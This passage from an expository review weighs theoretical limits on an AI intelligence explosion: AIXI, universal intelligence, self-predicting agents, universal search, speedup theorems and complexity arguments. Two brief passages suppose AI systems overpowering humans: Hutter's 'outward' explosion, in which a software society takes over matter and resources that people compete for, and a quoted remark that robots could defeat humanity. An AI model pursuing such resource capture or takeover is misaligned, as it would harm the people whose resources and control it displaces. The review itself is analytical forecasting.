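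Ebtekar and colleagues quantify what stored information contributes to prediction. They study a version of Solomonoff induction that can consult a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the internet. They measure loss in bits, so a predictor that gives the correct symbol a probability of one half loses one bit. Apart from a fixed constant, a predictor can beat this version by 1,000 bits on next year's sports results only if its code contains at least 1,000 bits of information about those results that the store lacks.

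Whether a program counts as short also depends on what stored data it can use. With internet access, a few lines of code can download a pretrained language model and make a powerful predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues add that people in 1960 could in principle have derived today's AI code from what they knew, given unlimited computing time, but not the observations from modern telescopes. A self-improving system might likewise work out better learning methods by computation alone, but it would still have to observe many facts about the world.

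Another commenter suggested that the laws of physics may be short, in which case a fairly simple learner could be enough for the real world. Wyeth replied that an agent sees the world from one place through limited sensors, and that describing this point of view may take a lot of information. For example, a robot couldn't work out what is in the next room from the laws of physics alone.

Some evidence suggests that a general learner doesn't need data from the world. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, researchers have trained a neural network to approximate Solomonoff induction using only the output of random programs. Sterkenburg doubts that comparing a predictor to Solomonoff induction means much, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it under some choice of programming language. Even a good approximation wouldn't show how fast the next system will improve.

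Wyeth's main concern is safety. If a short program turns into something that looks like noise, its initial simplicity may not make the result any safer. Legg's theorem doesn't address how quickly the program could obtain and learn from the information it needs, which is the more useful question for a forecaster.

### Predicting a more capable agent

Forecasters also face a difficulty unrelated to computability. They may be able to foresee that a more capable agent will succeed but not how, like the programmers of a strong chess program. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their skill levels apart, so he would guess the same move for either player in any position. His belief that Kasparov is stronger still has content, because it implies that Kasparov will probably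 win.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov with a pinball machine. Knowing the odds of each bounce is enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but the reader thought that knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves wouldn't be enough to predict the result. This is true of an amateur's rough odds, which are the same for both players and would make the game look even. With accurate odds for both players in every position, a computer could simulate thousands of games and count the wins. But a forecaster with such odds would already know a great deal about how experts play.

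Chess players use ratings instead. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should average a score of about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. A rating summarises the results of past games, and an unbuilt AI system has no results. The forecaster has to estimate its ability from the abilities of earlier systems, so the forecast depends on whether the trend across those systems will continue.

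A forecaster also needs to know what the agent is trying to do and how much skill can affect the outcome. Kasparov might prolong a game against a child to teach the child. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. If Kasparov began without a queen, Mr. G would almost certainly win.

A reliable forecast that Kasparov will win a chess game doesn't tell us how many moves he will need. Similarly, a forecaster might be confident that an AI system better than every human researcher would find a better way to train its successor, without knowing what it is. To predict how soon, the forecaster would also need to know how hard the remaining improvements are to find and how long each one takes to test.

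## Optimal agents as a ceiling on intelligence

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, to choosing actions. No other agent can outperform the resulting agent, AIXI, on an average that gives simpler environments more weight. If intelligence has a maximum, a forecaster might hope to use that maximum to estimate how far an intelligence explosion could go.

### How AIXI chooses an action

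AIXI interacts in turns with an environment but doesn't know which environment it is in. It therefore considers every computable one and gives each environment ν the starting weight 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI lowers an environment's weight when its predictions are poor. The weighted average of all the environments is called ξ.

Suppose only two turns remain. Let a₁ and a₂ be the actions, r₁ and r₂ the rewards, and e₁ and e₂ what the environment returns, including the rewards. AIXI picks the a₁ with the highest value of

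Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂).

To work this out, one starts with the last turn and finds the best a₂ for everything that might have happened in the first turn. One then chooses a₁, assuming the best a₂ will follow. A perfect chess program could work backwards in the same way from the ends of all possible games, but AIXI is not given the rules, as the chess program is, so it also has to average over all the rules that might apply. It will try an unfamiliar action if what it might learn is worth more than the reward it expects to give up.

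### A score with a maximum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same weights to define intelligence, which they describe informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π),

where V_μ(π) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ. They consider only environments in which the total reward is never more than 1.

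A toy version has three environments. In each one, the agent presses a left or right button twice, and each correct press pays 1/2. One agent always presses right. The other, a learner, presses left first, then presses left again if that paid and right if it didn't. The complexities here are made up:

| Environment | Correct presses | Complexity | Weight | "Always right" earns | The learner earns |
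|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left, left | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | right, right | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Switch | left, right | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score | | | | 0.3125 | 0.6875 |

The learner behaves as AIXI would if these were the only environments. If the first press is rewarded, the environment must be Left or Switch, and Left has four times the weight, so AIXI presses left again. No other strategy scores more than 0.6875. An agent that knew its environment in advance would score 0.875, but the learner has to use a press to find out which environment it is in. AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment, since "always right" gets twice as much reward in Right.

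The real measure covers infinitely many environments, but their weights add up to at most 1. Since no agent can earn more than 1 in any of them, no agent can score more than 1. AIXI has the highest score, so an "explosion" can't mean unlimited growth on this scale. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward and prove that an optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, still exists for any continuous utility function.

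The score favours agents that do well across many environments. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment and has a tiny weight in the score.

The score also doesn't account for computing time. Legg and Hutter left it out deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. A system that takes a century to choose each action therefore scores the same as one that chooses the same actions in a second each. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion are largely about AI systems doing research faster, and the score wouldn't measure much of that gain.

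### Whether a bounded score rules out an explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play has intelligence I = 1, and at time t the best program has intelligence t, so intelligence rises steadily to 1 and stops. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the intelligence of the same programs goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t.

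Even a slight gain can matter a great deal. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it is 90 per cent. Hutter makes a similar point about competition, where a tiny advantage may decide who wins everything. So what machines can do could still change enormously, even though their score has a maximum.

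Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence, since nothing suggests that evolution stopped near the top, but he says he can't rule this out.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase very quickly. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their world speed up together, the inhabitants won't notice anything, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If each doubling of their speed took half as long as the last, as it did for Yudkowsky's chip engineers, they would live through infinitely many years in a finite outside time without necessarily becoming any more intelligent. (Hutter expects physics to prevent an actual infinity.)

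People outside would see the society speed up until they couldn't follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they could measure only rough statistics. The society would probably also compress its data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter concludes that people inside and outside the society might both be unable to observe an intelligence explosion.

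This seems less important to a forecaster than the explosion's effects. If simulated chemists designed a century's worth of drugs in a week, people outside would notice the drugs even if they couldn't follow the chemistry. Hutter also describes an "outward" explosion, in which the society keeps turning more matter into computers. Outsiders would notice that too, because they would be competing with the society for resources and would probably lose.

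An AI company is more like the case in which only the agent speeds up. If an AI researcher thinks 100 times as fast as a person but has to wait two months for each training run, it has the equivalent of almost 17 years to think about each result. Hutter expects the extra thinking to improve its decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with so little information. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

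Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible in a simulated world with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve. He gives no real argument for this. His view conflicts with forecasts of an explosion driven by software alone, and the existence of AIXI doesn't help settle the disagreement.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever programming language defines the weights. If a program could, someone could write an environment that runs that program to find out what AIXI would do. The environment would give no reward as long as the agent does the same, and the maximum reward on every turn after the agent first does something else.

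This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight, say one in a million. As AIXI kept earning nothing, the reward it expected from carrying on would eventually fall below a millionth of the maximum. Doing something else would still be worth at least a millionth of the maximum, because AIXI's observations have all matched this environment and its weight hasn't fallen. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

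Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, under its original definition with an unlimited future, is not limit computable for some programming languages. One difficulty is that this definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Given a choice between a reward of 1 after which the environment ends and a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless future with no more rewards, the agent takes the 0.01. To apply this rule, it has to know which environments go on forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem with a definition that counts every reward, under which the agent takes the 1.

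Ties are another difficulty. If two actions are equally good but a program can only estimate their values, the estimates may keep overtaking each other by smaller and smaller amounts, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. This problem disappears if the agent can take any action whose value is within some small amount ε of the best. With this tolerance and the new definition, AIXI is limit computable for every programming language.

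A program could eventually settle on a nearly optimal action, but an agent with a deadline can't rely on this, because perhaps nobody will know when the program has settled.

### Why AIXI isn't a route

A program that rewrites itself by computable steps remains computable no matter how often it does so, so it can never become AIXI, which is not computable. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can score as close to the maximum as one likes. For example, suppose each turn's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. Rewards after the first 50 turns then carry about half a per cent of the total weight, so a program that stored AIXI's actions for those 50 turns would score almost as well as AIXI.

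If the agent has two actions and the environment two responses, a table of actions for every history over 50 turns has about 4 × 10²⁹ entries. Someone would also have to know which action to enter for each history. No single program could work out such tables for every number of turns, because that program would be computing AIXI. The theorem therefore shows that nearly optimal programs exist, but not how a self-improving system could find them.

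Hutter designed a computable version called AIXItl. It considers programs of up to l bits and gives each one up to t computing steps per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. On each turn, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. By this standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent that stays within the same limits and has such a proof.

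AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per turn. If programs can be up to 100 bits long (l), about 12 characters of text, and each runs for one second (t), a single action takes about 4 × 10²² years on one computer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each extra bit doubles the computation AIXItl needs, so even if all of that growth helped AIXItl, it would allow only 3.3 more bits a year, or about four characters of text in a decade.

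AI progress doesn't have to be slow just because AIXItl requires so much computation. Instead of trying every program, developers use training methods that find good programs with far less computation, though without AIXItl's guarantee. Strong chess programs similarly need far less computation than it would take to check every possible game.

### The choice of programming language

K(μ) depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal machine that runs the programs. In the toy example, another language might give Right a complexity of 1 bit, Switch 2 bits and Left 3 bits. The learner would then score 0.5, and "Always right" would score 0.625, the highest possible score in that language. The most intelligent agent would therefore be one that ignores everything that happens.

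Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change the ranking of agents, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple. For Solomonoff induction, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, whereas an agent may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

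Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". With the earlier slot machines, which pay out on 60 and 50 per cent of pulls, AIXI could start with most of its weight on an environment where everything is normal as long as it plays the worse machine, but any other action ends all reward forever. Playing the worse machine produces no evidence against this, so AIXI keeps playing it. A dogmatic prior can similarly commit AIXI to a rule that predicts only one binary symbol in three correctly, which is worse than guessing. AIXI abandons the rule only if it expects to earn almost nothing by following it.

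Leike and Hutter also prove that some versions of AIXI score almost as low as possible on another language's scale, and that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some language's scale. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result about dogmatic priors to more classes of environments.

Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Allowing only languages that can easily run programs written in some standard language would do little to exclude the dogmatic ones. If the dogma stops applying only when expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum, the dogmatic language needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Someone would also have to choose the standard language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective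 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity that motivates the weights.

An agent can escape a dogmatic prior by exploring more. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that eventually performs well on average over time, whatever language is used to define its prior. But it sometimes has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet that standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter.

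A maximum exists in every language, but a system's distance from it depends on the language. A forecaster therefore can't say that a system is, for example, a tenth of the way to the maximum without first choosing a language, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI also has a serious gap as a model of self-improvement, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can change how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI could open up its own computer and replace the program. AIXI could predict the rewards that would follow, but its plans would still have the original AIXI choosing every later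 action.

Wyeth and Hutter examined what seems the simplest repair, predicting the agent's actions in the same way as everything else. It can fail even in a very easy environment that just returns each action as the reward. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the repaired agent never learns this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. Adjusting the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for environments without randomness.

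*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions. AIXI plans every future action in advance, whereas Self-AIXI estimates how much reward each possible action would earn if it then behaved as usual, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its choices become part of its record, so it learns to predict better actions from itself, and this improves its later estimates. A chess player could improve similarly by choosing each move according to how their games usually go afterwards.

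Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's performance and AIXI's falls to zero in the long run. They aimed for Self-AIXI to match AIXI rather than behave optimally in every environment, because agents that meet certain stricter standards are certain to die. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents, using much simpler predictors. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

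The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own behaviour is among the possibilities it considers, and that unusual actions don't lead to situations it handles much worse than familiar ones. To see why this matters, suppose staying at home gives a reward of 1 per turn, while crossing a bridge takes two turns and gives a reward of 10 at the far side. If the agent expects to turn back halfway 95 per cent of the time, its expected reward for setting out is 0.5, compared with 2 for staying at home over the same two turns. So it stays at home and never discovers that it would carry on once it was on the bridge. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their assumption holds except in exotic cases, but haven't proved it.

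Self-AIXI predicts its own choices but still treats itself as separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents consider whole universes, each of which includes the agent and how it learns. Evidence about the agent can then also be evidence about the rest of the universe, especially if it contains similar agents.

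For example, suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will refuse, because refusing earns more points whatever the copy does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

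These agents can at least represent a universe in which they change. They rely on a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. Wyeth and Hutter admire an earlier version of AIXI that uses such oracles, and note that its near-optimal behaviour is limit computable. But they say it isn't clear how that agent treats recursive self-improvement, because it has unlimited computing power. Even if its universe includes the agent itself, an agent that can instantly compute everything it needs has no reason to look for a faster algorithm, which is one of the main things a real AI system could gain by rewriting itself.

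### The distance to the ceiling

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the endpoint of a scale that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. They also give an argument that current methods could go far along this scale. Learning to predict a huge variety of text, as language models do, roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, and developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding planning. This suggests that current methods may face no fundamental barrier, though Genewein and colleagues call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The argument also doesn't establish how much computing power or data each further step would take.

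They compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which lets engineers calculate how far an engine is from the maximum possible efficiency, though it doesn't tell them how to build a modern engine. An engine that takes in heat at 200 °C and releases it at 20 °C can turn at most 38 per cent of the heat into work. If it converts 10 per cent, its builders know that they could improve its efficiency by a factor of at most 3.8.

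Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI system, because neither its score nor AIXI's is computable. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating a system's score by testing it in randomly generated environments, but Legg and Veness say that building a practical test isn't straightforward (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). Even a good estimate would leave AIXI's own score unknown. The comparison also has to be fair. A language model would beat a newly started AIXI in a history quiz simply because AIXI wouldn't yet have read any history. Genewein and colleagues point out that one should either give AIXI the same training data as the model or compare AIXI with the method that trained the model.

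The theory is also little help in predicting how long progress will take. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance, but their theorem would still hold if Self-AIXI needed a trillion turns to make noticeable progress. A forecaster can conclude that this measure of intelligence has a maximum, but can't tell from the theory whether AI systems will approach it within a decade or ever. For the next few years, a more useful limit would be the performance of the best program that could run on available computers.

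## How much faster algorithms can become

An AI system could improve itself by finding faster programs for tasks it can already do. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single program that solves every problem whose answers are easy to check, and takes at most a constant number of times as long as the best program for each problem. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare running times, and by that measure the system would have little to gain. But the constant can be enormous, which leaves plenty of room for improvement in practice.

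### Universal search

Factoring is a problem of this kind. It takes some work to find two primes whose product is 8,633, but very little to check that 89 × 97 is right. Levin's search runs all possible programs side by side, checks whatever they print, and stops at the first correct answer. A program of l bits gets a share 2^(−l) of the running time. (In a suitable programming language, no program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.)

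The search can work in rounds. Round i lasts at most 2^i steps, and each program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) of them. Suppose a 10-bit program factors some number in 1,000 steps, including the check. In round 20 it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, so the search finds the factors by the end of that round at the latest. The 20 rounds together take about two million steps, about 2,000 times as many as the program needs by itself. The ratio may vary for larger numbers, but for this program it never exceeds 4,096.

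If some program could factor any n-digit number in about n³ steps, Levin's search would already do it in a constant times n³ steps, even if nobody had found that program. But if the program is 100 bits long, the constant is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, so the search may take 40 trillion years even when the program finishes in a billionth of a second. The proof searcher in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine divides its time in the same way and has the same problem.

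Hutter later found an algorithm that replaces this multiplying constant with 5 and doesn't require answers that are easy to check. It starts from a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. It then searches for proofs that some other program p always gives the same answers and takes at most t(x) steps on input x. Meanwhile, it works out these time limits for the programs it has found so far and runs the one with the lowest limit. Its total running time is at most

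5·t(x) + d·T(x) + c,

where T(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit t(x), and d and c depend on p but not on x. The term c includes the search for the proof and roughly doubles with each extra bit of proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, makes c at least 10³⁰⁰ steps. On sufficiently large inputs this no longer matters, and Hutter's algorithm is then only about five times slower than p, provided that the limit is quick to calculate. No one will ever have an input that large.

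Computer scientists usually compare programs by how fast their running times grow with input size, and ignore constant factors. By that standard, an AI system that began with Levin's search would have almost nothing left to gain. In practice, it could run 10³⁰ times as fast if it found the right 100-bit program and used it directly.

A system can also reduce the constant by learning. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) describes a version of universal search that reuses its solutions to earlier problems. In one experiment, it discovered code that changed which programs it tried first, and this made the search 1,000 times as fast. Shortening the target program by 10 bits would give about the same speedup. Ten 1,000-fold speedups in a row would cancel the factor of 10³⁰, but one experiment can't show that a system could keep making them.

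### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it far faster on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first takes t steps, the second might take only log t, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would become 1,000. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on forever.

Blum constructed such a problem from a list of all programs. Each program has a time allowance on each input, and programs further down the list have smaller allowances. For each input in turn, he looks for the first program that isn't yet crossed off and answers within its allowance. He crosses that program off and defines the right answer as something other than what it printed. Any program that is too fast therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

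The obvious way to solve the problem is to run the listed programs and see which of them finish in time. The early ones have the largest allowances, so they use up most of the running time. A faster method skips the first 100 programs and instead stores a table of which of them get crossed off and at which inputs. This table is finite because no program is crossed off twice. Skipping the first 200 programs is faster still.

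Filling in the table is the difficult part. To know that program 57 never gets crossed off, we must know what it does on infinitely many inputs, and no program can settle such questions in general, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Blum later proved that no computable method can turn every program for a given problem into one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. For many problems, though, a computable method can produce a program that is faster on infinitely many inputs, but that program may be no faster on the rest.

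A self-improving system therefore couldn't count on finding one faster program after another in Blum's endless series, even though they all exist. This doesn't contradict the results of Levin and Hutter. Levin's search needs answers that are easy to check, which Blum's problems don't have, and Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that have a proof that they are correct and fast. Blum's problems are also very artificial, and a speed-up may begin only at inputs too large for anyone to use.

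### A model with very fast improvement

Theorems about the best program give little information about how an improving system might reach it. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gives a simple mathematical model of this process, with a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. At each step the current program proposes another at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current program. The system switches if the proposed program has a lower score. A program's score is the average number of steps the system would need to reach the target from it, so a program scores well if it is good at leading to better programs.

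One of Wang's examples has four programs, with p₁ as the target. Program p₂ proposes p₁ three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. Program p₃ proposes all four equally often. It would need 4 steps on average if it had to reach p₁ directly, but it can also switch to p₂, which reduces the average to 8/3. Program p₄ never proposes p₁, but it proposes p₂ 58 per cent of the time and needs about 3.06 steps on average.

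Wang then simulated sets of between 2 and 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The starting program guessed uniformly among all of them, and every other program chose from its own random selection of 10 to 100. The average number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Uniform guessing among a million programs would take a million steps on average.

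The result depends mostly on the score. A typical program in the simulation can propose about 55 others, and those can propose about 3,000 between them. After four moves, the system could reach almost any of the million programs. It only needs a way to choose each move, which the score provides. Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores in advance took more time than checking every program to find the best one.

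A real system would have to estimate the scores, perhaps by testing each program on a design task. Wang suggests this but leaves open what happens if the scores are noisy or biased. The model also leaves out the programs' history and assumes that every step takes the same time. The model is therefore good evidence that self-improvement can be fast if a system can recognise a better improver with little computation, but it is no evidence that a system can do this. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, even rough estimates took a lot of computation.

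### The argument that hard problems slow self-improvement

The writer Ramez Naam argued that better minds are harder to design, and that this will prevent a sudden explosion in intelligence. His evidence comes from problems such as simulating molecules. Computing power has become trillions of times cheaper since the 1950s, but chemists still can't simulate large molecules exactly, because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Naam's argument at length and replies to it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

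Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the work. That is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Naam concluded that the process doesn't reach "escape velocity". Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a mind as intelligent as the original.

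Much depends on whether each generation can use the work of earlier ones. The table below uses Naam's N² rule and his assumption that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. It also assumes that every generation lasts equally long.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each starts from scratch | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Each builds on earlier work | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
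| Each starts from scratch, but has twice as much computing as the last | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

With fixed computing power, intelligence stays below 4 if each generation starts from scratch. If the work accumulates, intelligence rises by almost 2 per generation, so it neither explodes nor stops growing. If computing power doubles every generation, intelligence doubles too, but this requires building more computers. Gwern objects mainly that Naam's figures are based on fixed computing power, when a powerful agent could obtain more.

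Naam thought the difficulty might even grow exponentially, as the running time of the best exact methods does on some famous problems. Complexity theory studies how the resources a problem needs grow with its size. A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips.

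### Gwern's replies

Gwern thinks nearly every step of the argument is doubtful or false. According to the argument, intelligent agents have to solve hard problems, and even the best agent can solve only small instances of them. A better agent would therefore solve slightly larger instances, for slightly greater rewards, with only small consequences in the long run.

NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case. People have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest, which is close enough for delivery companies. An agent can also avoid a hard problem by changing its surroundings. For example, a warehouse can put barcodes on the floor so that its robots don't have to see as well as people do.

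Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers. He mentioned chess and Go while making this argument, but Gwern pointed out that these games refute it. Both are hard in the same theoretical sense, and computers play them much better than people do.

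Mathematics has since become a better example than the games. Finding a proof of limited length is a typical hard search problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he recalls this and admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. Although nobody had proved that P equals NP, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by one of its models in October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, the company had tried about 4,000 open problems, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average.

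Gwern's reply about computing power is weaker. In the same time, a computer a million times as fast can handle inputs 1,000 times as large if a task takes n² steps, but only about 20 items larger if it takes 2ⁿ steps. Buying more computers therefore works well for Naam's n² example but poorly for exponentially difficult tasks, unless the agent can also find a shortcut.

Like Hutter, Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo's rating implied a 94 per cent score against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Animal brains are a looser comparison. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern suspects that each extra neuron added less than the one before, but humans still transformed the planet.

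Finally, an AI could change the world without being better than people at any single task. Producing a human Go champion takes millions of children and more than 15 years, whereas copying a Go program takes moments. But this argument is about the effects of AI in general, and it doesn't imply that copies of an AI would quickly find ways to improve AI.

### Where complexity theorists would object

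Complexity theorists have reasons to be more cautious than Gwern about typical cases and approximations. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) agree in their notes for students, *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, that programs often solve practical logic problems very efficiently, but add that some practical cases still take these programs exponential time. Cryptography relies on problems that are supposed to be hard for almost every randomly chosen key, so its typical case is meant to be as hard as the worst.

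Settling for an approximation isn't a general way around NP-hardness, because guaranteeing a good approximation can be NP-hard too. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera at one end or both. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. The results OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof of this conjecture. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular city may still get a nearly perfect plan.

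Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist, still agrees with Gwern on the central point. In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he writes that if P and NP differ, this limits digital computers and plausibly human brains too, so robots would only need better imperfect methods than ours to defeat humanity. Naam's argument therefore doesn't prove that AI can't greatly surpass people. It could still be right about speed, because nobody knows how much harder each improvement to AI will be to find, and the complexity of route planning isn't much of a guide.

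### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most claims that a problem is hard depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the most important turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, with conditions such as "a is true or b is true or c is false". Trying every combination of values can take 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. A stronger version, SETH, states roughly that hardly any improvement on 2ⁿ is possible once the conditions may contain more variables.

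In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. AI systems disproved them a decade later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs in less than 2^(cn) time for every positive c, once n is large enough, and also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. OpenAI's model independently found a similar result.

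Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from a factor that matters less, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

n · log log n / √(log n).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With base-two logarithms, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables. If the constant is also 1, the method is no faster at that size than trying every combination. The fraction reaches one half at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

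The real method is even less practical than this suggests. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It therefore tries every combination on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. Practical programs instead guess some values, work out why a guess led to a contradiction, and record a new condition that prevents the same mistake. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new method will ever beat them.

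The refutation removes the support for many theoretical claims. For example, the obvious way to find k people in a network of n who all know one another is to try every group of k, which takes about n^k attempts. Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that no method could greatly reduce this exponent for every k. They had also used SETH to argue that finding the fewest single-letter changes that turn one long text into another must take time roughly proportional to the square of the texts' length. These claims may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they now need another argument.

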